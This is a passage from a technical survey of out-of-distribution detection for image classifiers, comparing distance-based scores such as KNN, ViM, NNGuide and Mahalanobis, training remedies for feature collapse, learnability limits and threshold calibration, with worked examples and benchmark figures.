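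Only two augreg transformers and an ordinary ResNet-50 did worse on the five-set average. The ResNet-50's miss rate fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near sets but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far sets, so the length of its features had been helping to expose far OOD inputs. Some detectors use feature length deliberately. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (Noh, Jeong and Lee, 2023) combines the feature norm with the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein suspect that such methods need a specially trained network, because in the off-the-shelf networks they examined, a long feature vector could belong to either an in-distribution or an OOD input.

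## Distance to stored training examples and to the training subspace

The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training features by their averages and a covariance matrix. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, skipped the summary and compared each test input with the training features themselves. Their k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) detector works as follows:

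1. Run every training image through the encoder, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the resulting vectors $z_1,\dots,z_n$.
2. Compute the test input's feature vector and divide it by its length too, which gives $z$.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from $z$ to every stored vector and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest distance as the distance score, $s(x)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|_2$.

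The squared distance between two unit-length vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the detector in effect searches for training images whose features point in a similar direction. Without normalising the vectors to unit length, the miss rate on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points. In that network, unlike many that Müller and Hein examined, in-distribution images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, and two long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small.

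### A class that one Gaussian cannot describe

Suppose a class contains two kinds of picture and one feature separates them. Five training images have the values 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and five more have the same values with a minus sign. (The example skips the normalisation to keep the numbers simple.) A Gaussian fitted to the class has mean 0 and variance 9.02. Now compare a new in-distribution input at 3.05 with an OOD input at 0, in the middle of the gap:

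| Score | In-distribution input at 3.05 | OOD input at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1.03 | 0 |
| Distance to the 3rd neighbour | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| Distance to the 6th neighbour | 5.85 | 3.0 |

The OOD input gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score because it is exactly at the class average, where the class has no images. With $k=3$, the KNN score ranks the two inputs correctly.

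The KNN score needs no Gaussian assumption because it estimates how densely the training features lie around $z$, whatever their overall shape. A ball that just reaches the $k$-th neighbour, at distance $r_k$, has some volume $V(r_k)$, and the estimated density is

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k-1}{n\,V(r_k)}$$

Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on the KNN distance gives the same decisions as the optimal classifier based on estimated feature densities. The proof assumes that OOD features are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions, which is doubtful for near-OOD inputs.

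A standard normality test on the features of each class also rejected the Gaussian at the 5% level. With a large sample, such a test can reject a distribution over small deviations, so the detection results are better evidence. For an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the average miss rate over five OOD sets was 29.2% with KNN and 37.9% with the Mahalanobis distance. But the Mahalanobis distance did much better on house numbers, missing 9.2% compared with 28.0% for KNN. On photographs of places, it missed 83.5% compared with 47.8%. KNN also used normalised features, which the standard Mahalanobis distance doesn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the Gaussian assumption.

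### Choosing k and thinning the store

A small $k$ makes the score sensitive to stray training images. If the class in the example also had one mislabelled image at 0, the OOD input at 0 would score 0 with $k=1$ but 2.8 with $k=3$. With a large $k$, the $k$-th nearest neighbour can lie outside the input's own cluster. With $k=6$, the in-distribution input's sixth neighbour is in the other cluster, and the ranking in the table reverses.

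Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ between 1 and 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These values don't rise with class size, since CIFAR-100 has a larger $k$ than CIFAR-10 but a tenth as many training images per class. Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well as using the distance to the $k$-th.

Storing a feature vector of 2,048 numbers for each of the 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.5 billion numbers, or 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Keeping a random 1% of the vectors cuts this to about 100 megabytes. The engineer then divides $k$ by 100 too, because a ball that holds 1,000 of the original vectors will hold about 10 of the sample. For the best ImageNet network in the study, sampling raised the miss rate only from 38.5% to 39.2%. It also cut the time per image from 10.5 to 7.0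 milliseconds, the same as for the softmax baseline.

### Why distances lose contrast in high dimensions

A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the features are independent and equally spread, the average of this sum grows in proportion to the number of features $d$, but its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt d$. The distances therefore vary less relative to their average as $d$ grows. For random points in a unit cube, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of its average with two features and 2.6% with 2,048.

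Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, took up this problem for KNN detectors. They start from a result of 1999 about the nearest and furthest of a set of random points, at distances $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ from a reference point:

$$\lim_{d\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}\right]=0$$

In their example, 50,000 points lie at random in a 2,048-dimensional cube. A smaller cube that holds ten of them needs sides 99.58% as long as the original's, so a point's ten nearest neighbours are hardly close to it.

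Trained features keep more contrast than this because they are neither independent nor equally spread, as Kamoi and Kobayashi's split into directions showed. Ghosal and colleagues do show, however, that the guarantee for KNN weakens as the number of features $m$ grows. If $\Delta(m)$ is the true difference in average density between the in-distribution and OOD regions, the difference that KNN estimates satisfies

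$$\hat\Delta(m)\;\ge\;\Delta(m)-O\!\left(\Big(\frac{k}{n}\Big)^{1/m}+k^{-1/2}\right)$$

With $k=10$ and $n=50{,}000$, the term $(k/n)^{1/m}$ is 0.014 for two features and 0.996 for 2,048. The result is a lower bound, so a large error term doesn't prove that detection fails. Removing features can also hurt, because $\Delta(m)$ can shrink if the removed features helped to separate the two groups.

Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN) changes how the network computes its logits during training. An ordinary logit for class $c$ sums the products $w_{c,i}\,h_i(x)$ over all features $i$. SNN sums only the $s$ largest products, so each class has to rely on a small set of features, which can differ from image to image. Features that respond to a tail or a nose might matter for dogs but not for birds. The rest of the training is unchanged, and the detector then computes the usual KNN distance on the full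 normalised feature vector.

On CIFAR-100, SNN lowered the average miss rate from 47.2% to 31.3%, with slightly better classification accuracy and slightly shorter training time. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the miss rate fell from 18.5% to 15.0% on far OOD inputs and from 58.3% to 50.1% on near ones. Subsets of a quarter of the features worked best, and 5% was too few. The choice of features also mattered, since random subsets gave a miss rate of 42.2% on CIFAR-100 and subsets of the least relevant features gave 64.0%, worse than ordinary training.

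The final distance still uses every feature, so these gains come from how training reshapes the features. They aren't evidence that loss of contrast limited ordinary KNN. SNN also requires retraining, so it isn't a post-hoc method.

### The part of a feature vector outside the training subspace

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and measures features only along directions in which the training features extend little. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) first moves the origin of the feature space so that the logits have no constant term. It then finds the $D$ directions in which the training features extend furthest from this origin. These directions span the principal subspace. The residual score is the length $\|h_\perp\|$, where $h_\perp$ is the part of a feature vector perpendicular to this subspace.

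If the principal subspace is spanned by the first two of three axes, the vectors (3, 4, 2) and (30, 40, 2) both have a residual of 2. The Mahalanobis distance also emphasises low-variance directions, but the residual weights all directions outside the subspace equally and ignores those inside it. Computing the residual requires no class labels. Wang and colleagues set the subspace dimension to $D=1000$ for networks with more than 1,500 features and $D=512$ for smaller ones, and their results changed little over a wide range of $D$.

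The residual misses OOD images that stay inside the subspace but match no class well. Wang and colleagues therefore combined it with the logits by adding a "virtual" class to the softmax, with the logit $l_0=\alpha\|h_\perp\|$. The constant $\alpha$ is the average top logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts the two quantities on the same scale. The virtual-logit matching (ViM) score is the probability of the virtual class:

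$$s(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha\|h_\perp\|}}{e^{\alpha\|h_\perp\|}+\sum_k e^{l_k}}$$

Suppose the average top logit is 12 and the average residual is 4, so $\alpha=3$. An image with logits 12, 2 and 1 and a residual of 4 gets a score of 50%. Raising the residual to 6 increases the score to 99.8%. Keeping the residual at 4 but changing the logits to 8, 7 and 6 gives 97.3%. An unusually large residual or a weak match to the classes can therefore help identify an OOD input.

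The score ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha\|h_\perp\|-\log\sum_k e^{l_k}$. The second term, including its minus sign, is the energy score, a common detector based only on logits. These are AUROC figures for BiT, a residual network trained on ImageNet:

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | Average of four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Residual | 97.7% | 76.8% | 84.1% |
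| Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% |

The residual helped most on Textures, where it averaged 8.16, and least on iNaturalist, where it averaged 4.65. A detector that used only the class probabilities scored 93.0% on iNaturalist, higher than ViM. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset, ViM averaged 96.2%, barely above the Mahalanobis distance at 96.0%.

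### Nearest-neighbour guidance

Class scores can also complement the KNN distance. A fox might have features close to those of cats and dogs, so its KNN distance is small, but a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about it. An image unlike any animal may get a confident prediction but have no close neighbours. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, multiply the two kinds of evidence. Let $c(x)=\log\sum_k e^{l_k}$ be the classifier's confidence in the test input, and $c_i$ its confidence in stored image $i$. With the sign reversed so that larger means further away, their NNGuide score is

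$$s(x)=-\,c(x)\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_{(i)}\cos\big(z_{(i)},z\big)$$

The sum runs over the $k$ stored images with the largest products $c_i\cos(z_i,z)$. This favours neighbours that the classifier recognises clearly over odd or mislabelled training images. By default, $k=10$ and the store holds 1% of the training images.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, KNN missed 42.7% of OOD images and the energy score missed 40.0%. Multiplying the two scores reduced this to 33.5%, and NNGuide missed 27.8%. Without weighting by the neighbours' confidences, NNGuide missed 36.2%, so the weighting accounts for much of the gain. NNGuide did best with a RegNet, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger dataset, where it missed 16.5% and ViM missed 21.4%. On CIFAR-100 it improved only slightly on the energy score, from 66.3% to 64.6%. Park and colleagues attribute this to a weaker network, since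 NNGuide depends on both good features and a good classifier.

### Training features for distance

If retraining is possible, the training itself can arrange the features so that distances separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Contrastive learning makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give them similar features. For a pair with unit-length vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

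$$-\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The sum covers the other images in the batch, and $\tau$ is a small constant. Minimising the loss pulls the pair together and pushes other images away. The supervised version treats any two images of the same class as a pair.

*SSD* (2021), by Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, applies this to unlabelled data. After contrastive training, the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance on the normalised features, without class averages. It outperformed most detectors that use no labels and sometimes matched or beat supervised ones. The extension with labels, SSD+, uses supervised contrastive training and one Gaussian per class. Sun and colleagues compared SSD+ with KNN on the same networks, and these are their average miss rates:

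| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary | KNN | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 16.5% | 63.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | KNN | 11.1% | 38.5% |

Contrastive training improved both scores by more than ten points. Some of this may come from longer training, since the contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100. KNN kept its lead over the Mahalanobis distance after contrastive training, and the lead was much larger on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues suggest that modeling each class as a Gaussian becomes less realistic with 1,000 varied classes.

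Contrastive training compares individual images and doesn't directly control where whole classes end up. CIDER, a method Ming and colleagues proposed in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), controls this directly with two losses. The compactness loss pulls unit-length features towards a central direction for their class, and the dispersion loss pushes the central directions of different classes apart. The most even arrangement of ten classes puts every pair of central directions about 96 degrees apart. Compact classes leave more empty space between them, and an OOD input that lands there can have a large KNN distance.

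### The scores on the same networks

Müller and Hein's test of 44 ImageNet networks included the post-hoc scores, averaged over five OOD sets. The storage figures here assume 2,048 features:

| Score | Class labels needed | Numbers to store | Settings to choose | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | no | 2.5 billion, or 25 million with a 1% store | $k$, size of store | 48.9% |
| NNGuide | no | 25 million with a 1% store | $k$, size of store, class score | 44.8% |
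| ViM | no | about 2 million | $D$ | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | yes | about 6 million | none | 42.5% |

Of these four scores, ViM had the lowest miss rate on 18 networks, the Mahalanobis distance on 14 and NNGuide on 12. Plain KNN was never the best, and it beat the Mahalanobis distance on only nine networks. The differences between networks are large:

| Network | KNN | NNGuide | ViM | Mahalanobis |
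|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained | 31.2% | 26.6% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained | 40.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 54.3% | 45.6% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| DeiT3-L, not pretrained | 54.0% | 72.5% | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 67.8% | 64.1% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 47.0% | 41.9% | 72.0% | 95.5% |

NNGuide improved on KNN for 41 of the 44 networks. On DeiT3-L, one of the exceptions, the energy score alone missed 80.5% of OOD images, which fits Park and colleagues' warning about poor class scores.

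The contrastive ResNet-50 reverses the usual order, apparently because of feature length. Contrastive training controls only the direction of the features, and ViM and the plain Mahalanobis distance also depend on their length, while KNN and NNGuide don't. Mahalanobis++ normalises the features, which lowers the Mahalanobis miss rate on this network from 95.5% to 44.5%. It also has a lower miss rate than KNN on all 44 networks. For ImageNet networks, KNN's early advantage over the Mahalanobis distance probably came more from normalisation than from avoiding the Gaussian assumption.

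KNN does relatively better on smaller datasets. Over eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, its average miss rate was 50.9%, compared with 51.3% for ViM and 52.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on small image datasets, including NNGuide and ViM but not KNN. With convolutional networks trained from scratch, logit-based scores were strongest on near OOD inputs, and NNGuide was among the best on far ones. With fine-tuned vision transformers, ViM and other residual-based scores were among the best at every distance.

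## How the network's training limits what a distance can reveal

Every distance score is computed from the feature vector $h(x)$. If the encoder maps two inputs to the same features, they have the same Mahalanobis distance, KNN distance and residual, and no other formula applied to those features can distinguish them.

In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues give a small example. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both vary around 0 with a variance of 1. Apart from some noise, the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so a classifier can reach the best possible accuracy while ignoring $x_2$. Compare an encoder that drops $x_2$ with one that keeps a tenth of it:

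| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Features if $h(x)=x_1$ | Features if $h(x)=(x_1,\,0.1\,x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1000) | 1 | (1, 100) |

The second input is 1,000 standard deviations from anything in the training data. The first encoder completely removes the direction in which it is unusual, so no feature distance can tell it from the ordinary input above it. The second encoder only shrinks that direction, and the Mahalanobis distance recovers the full 1,000 standard deviations because the training features have a standard deviation of only 0.1 there.

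Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this removal feature collapse. Whether it is a fault depends on what $x_2$ means. A value of 1,000 should raise an alarm if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier should ignore $x_2$ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels don't show which case applies.

The same thing happens with photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an 18-layer residual network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. The network classified the three training classes with 95% accuracy, but the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, presumably because telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the details that separate cats from dogs. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of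 53.7%, barely better than chance.

Test accuracy does not show whether a network's features have collapsed. In a toy experiment in *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022), two small networks both reached about 99% accuracy, although the features of one had collapsed.

### Keeping feature distances in step with input distances

One remedy is to train the encoder so that different inputs keep different features. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, state the goal as a two-sided Lipschitz condition, also called a bi-Lipschitz condition:

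$$L_1\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound, with $L_1>0$, rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops small changes to the input from causing large changes in the features. In the example, the encoder that drops $x_2$ violates the lower bound for every positive $L_1$, while the other encoder satisfies both bounds with $L_1=0.1$ and $L_2=1$.

The condition can't hold for every possible image, because a continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must map some different inputs to the same point. Liu and colleagues therefore state the condition only for realistic inputs and a distance that reflects meaning. Nobody has a formula for that distance, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes how hard it is to choose a distance for high-dimensional data. Pixel distance is a poor substitute because it would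 require the encoder to preserve even a two-pixel shift.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, encourages the condition with a gradient penalty. DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one central point $e_c$ per class, a running average of the features of that class. For each class it computes

$$K_c(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

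Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the number of entries in $e_c$, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. $K_c$ is 1 at the central point and approaches 0 far from it. The nearest central point gives the predicted class, and the distance to it is the distance score. Training adds the penalty

$$\lambda\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\|^2-1\Big)^2$$

which is smallest when the summed outputs change at a rate of 1 as the input changes. A one-sided version that penalised only rates above 1 was not enough. It permits a constant function, which collapses everything.

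Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the two-sided penalty speculative. The gradient of a single sum measures the sum's sensitivity in only one direction of input space. The function can be flat in all the others, so collapse remains mathematically possible.

Spectral normalization is a cheaper method, designed for residual networks. A residual block adds a correction $g(u)$ to its input $u$. The method limits each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If this keeps $g$ from stretching any difference by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, the triangle inequality gives

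$$(1-\alpha)\|u-u'\|\;\le\;\|u+g(u)-u'-g(u')\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\|u-u'\|$$

Such a block can't merge two different inputs, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, the lower factor is about 0.001 and the upper one about 58. Other layers can also break the bounds. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalization, a rescaling step used throughout residual networks, could stretch differences by a factor of up to about 12.

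Two detectors build on spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows as features move away from those of the training data. SNGP left batch normalization unconstrained. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced DDU, which keeps the ordinary softmax layer, fits one Gaussian to the features of each class after training, and flags inputs whose features have low density under those Gaussians. This density score is close to a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class, so DDU's main novelty is in how the network is trained.

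### What the constraint achieved and what it cost

The usual baseline is a deep ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose combined prediction gives the uncertainty. Using a single network, DUQ matched or beat ensembles at telling clothing images from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. SNGP was competitive with ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of chatbot requests, some of them outside the chatbot's scope. It also beat the other single-network methods in the comparison.

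DUQ proved hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with DUQ on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet failed to reach reasonable quality, probably because of the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalization and tuning the settings carefully made training work, but the results remained unstable. On house numbers, the modified DUQ scored 88.7% with a spread of 6.3 points, compared with 89.6% and a spread of 1.6 points for DDU, and 82.9% for the ensemble.

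These results don't show that the Lipschitz condition caused the gains. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) tested the components separately and attributed most of the protection against collapse to the residual connections, which ordinary residual networks already have. The full constraint improved detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On harder tasks it made no significant difference, and it lowered accuracy on shifted images of the training classes. For example, an encoder that has to preserve colour also passes on colour changes that the classifier should ignore.

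*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It combined DUQ with networks that satisfy both bounds by design, and detection improved when the training set was clothing images and the OOD inputs were digits or letters. These are small greyscale images, so the result fits the pattern of gains on simple tasks. A later review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still warns that such methods are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

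### How the training recipe changes detection

Most networks in use have no such constraint, but their training differs in many other ways. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) isolates these differences by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes include contrastive training, many kinds of image augmentation, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The paper tests 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, using eight OOD sets.

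More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detection. Up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Most of the networks in this range had adversarial training. Above 76.2%, the correlation was −0.08, which suggests that accuracy beyond the baseline is almost no help in predicting detection performance.

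The type of OOD set accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either one alone. A detector that does well on the original ResNet-50 can therefore do badly on a network with the same architecture trained with a newer recipe. Recipes that blend training images tend to compress the features and make them sparser, which hurts detectors that rely on particular activation sizes.

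Across the 56 networks, the AUROC of distance scores was among the more stable, partly because these scores depend less on whether the classifier is right. GRAM is a detector that compares statistics of the activations in many layers.

| Score | Correctly classified images against OOD | Misclassified images against OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

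The softmax baseline is slightly ahead on images that the network classifies correctly, but not on those it misclassifies. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores such as KNN, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis distance. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, although a preliminary check on vision transformers gave consistent results.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used their comparison of 22 scores across three training methods to ask whether measurements of a network's features can predict which detector will suit it. The measurements describe neural collapse, a pattern in which the training features of each class contract towards the class average and the last layer's weights line up with these averages. Neural collapse differs from feature collapse because it removes differences within a training class, and an OOD input may still land elsewhere.

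Networks with similar measurements had similar detector rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better when neural collapse was strong, while scores based on residuals did better when it was weak, as in the fine-tuned transformers.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then fitted a predictor on one convolutional architecture and applied it to another, where it picked a shortlist of about eight detectors for each network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. This comparison favors the shortlist, because it counts the best of about eight detectors against one, and an engineer would still have to choose among the eight. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, the gap was about 36% smaller on near and mid-distance OOD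 sets and 65% smaller on far ones. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, however, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor.

They also cite work by Harun and colleagues in which stronger neural collapse improved OOD detection but hurt accuracy on shifted images. This result is in tension with the Lipschitz remedy, because a lower bound on feature distances limits that collapse. It suggests that, for detection, preserving differences between familiar images matters less than keeping unfamiliar images out of the tight clusters.

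Pulling features towards the classes at test time does not reliably bring the same benefit. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that AUROC depends on the order of in-distribution and OOD scores. Suppose an in-distribution input has a distance of 3 and an OOD input a distance of 4. If attraction lowers these to 2.5 and 2, both inputs are closer to the classes, but the detector now ranks them in the wrong order. The change in AUROC is the share of such pairs that attraction puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. In their experiments, a rule that raised AUROC on validation data lowered it on the target benchmarks. The pre-processing step that Lee and colleagues added to the Mahalanobis distance carries the same risk.

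### What in-distribution data alone can determine

Even an encoder that discards nothing leaves a problem, because the detector doesn't know where OOD inputs will appear. Suppose there is one feature, and its in-distribution values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The OOD values have the same variance, but their mean is 2 in one case and −2 in the other. These are the AUROC values of three scores:

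| Score | OOD mean of 2 | OOD mean of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| The feature value | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| The feature value with its sign reversed | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Distance from the in-distribution mean | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The best score differs between the two cases, even though the training data is the same. The distance is a sensible compromise that works in both, but it loses 6.6 points, and no amount of in-distribution data can recover them.

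Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study such limits in general. Roughly, a detection problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough in-distribution data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector for each pair of distributions the problem allows. They derive a condition that every learnable problem must meet and use it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. They add that some assumptions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

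In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition from uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every allowed distribution, to non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the distribution. Under this definition, several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases.

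Suppose every OOD input lies more than 1 unit from the region that in-distribution inputs occupy. With enough training points, nearly every new in-distribution input has a neighbour within 1 unit and no OOD input does, so a nearest-neighbour distance with a threshold of 1 separates them. The number of points needed depends on how widely the region spreads, so no fixed number is enough for all regions. The gap must also exist in feature space, and the dogs in the three-class experiment had none.

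### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misdirected. A distance detector measures whether an input has unusual features, while its user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input with features $h$ is one of them:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid h)}{P(\text{in-distribution}\mid h)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(h)}{p_{\text{in}}(h)}$$

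A distance is at best a stand-in for $p_{\text{in}}$ and carries no information about $p_{\text{out}}$. In the one-feature example with an OOD mean of 2, a typical detector would flag an input at −3 as unusual, even though its density is almost 3,000 times higher under the in-distribution Gaussian than under the OOD one. An input at 1 looks ordinary, but the two densities are equal there.

A more accurate model of the training features can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they did so, the Gaussian model fitted the in-distribution features less and less well, but detection improved at every step.

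They also measured two sources of error on four ImageNet networks. The first is overlap between in-distribution and OOD features. To estimate it, they trained a linear classifier on features from both groups and counted whatever it could not separate as irreducible error. The second is noise from irrelevant directions. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions, chosen with access to the OOD images, raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance without knowing what kind of OOD inputs to expect.

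The overlap shrinks slowly as networks get larger. Even DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% on a hard set of unfamiliar classes.

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for this error, because a distance can separate features that a linear classifier cannot. For example, if the training features form clusters at 3 and −3 and the OOD features lie at 0, no linear score does better than chance, but the KNN distance separates the groups perfectly. On the hard set, however, the best of six ordinary detectors consistently scored below the linear classifier, as the estimate implied.

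A detector doesn't need to work for every conceivable OOD distribution, and an assumption about $p_{\text{out}}$ makes it possible to say which detector is best. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is uniform, ranking inputs by $p_{\text{in}}$ is optimal. Sun and colleagues relied on a similar assumption to justify the KNN distance. If examples of the expected OOD inputs are available, the network can learn an extra class for them.

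Li and colleagues tested that second option by training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It could learn to separate the extra class from the other two, but what it learned did not extend to OOD objects in general.

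Li and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar classes with a standard classifier is "often not a sensible objective". That is fair for a three-class network that can't tell dogs from cats, but too sweeping for large pretrained networks, which they agree generally detect such classes better. Müller and Hein's best network caught more than 80% of the OOD images in NINCO at 95% acceptance, without having seen any of them. The same network may not keep the differences that matter in another application, so an engineer has to test it on the kinds of OOD input expected there.

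## Choosing the threshold and keeping the false alarm rate where it was set

AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a working detector needs one to decide whether to flag or accept an input. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms people can handle for each correct flag.

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are OOD. A detector that catches 80% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate raises 800 correct flags and 49,950 false ones, so about one flag in 63 is correct. This isn't a weak detector. If the scores of both groups follow Gaussians with the same variance, its AUROC is 96%. Under that assumption, stricter thresholds give these numbers:

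| False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 |
| 1% | 564 | 9,990 |
| 0.1% | 273 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 100 |

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector has to miss 89% of the OOD inputs. AUROC is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but this system could use only the lowest of those rates. A detector with a lower AUROC could do better at those rates.

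### Two errors in calibration

Error rates measured before deployment can be wrong in two common ways. The first is to tune the detector on the kind of OOD input that later appears in the test. Lee and colleagues did this with their full detector. Because an engineer often has no real OOD images, they also tried tuning it on in-distribution images altered by the fast gradient sign method. These are the shares of OOD images detected at 95% acceptance, for a residual network trained on CIFAR-100:

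| OOD images | Tuned on the same OOD dataset | Tuned without real OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 90.9% | 56.6% |

ODIN fell from 62.7% to 12.2% on house numbers, below the 20.3% of the softmax baseline, which has nothing to tune. But with a network trained on house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector lost less than five points on each of three OOD datasets. An engineer can't tell in advance how large the loss will be, so the right-hand column is the safer estimate of the detector's performance on unfamiliar inputs.

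The second error is to set the threshold on the data used to fit the detector. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did this at first with a Mahalanobis detector that used a separate covariance matrix for each CIFAR-10 class. The target false alarm rate was 5%, but the rate on held-out images was 77%. The detector had seemed to withstand an attack only because it flagged almost everything. Setting the threshold on held-out data brought the rate down to about 4%.

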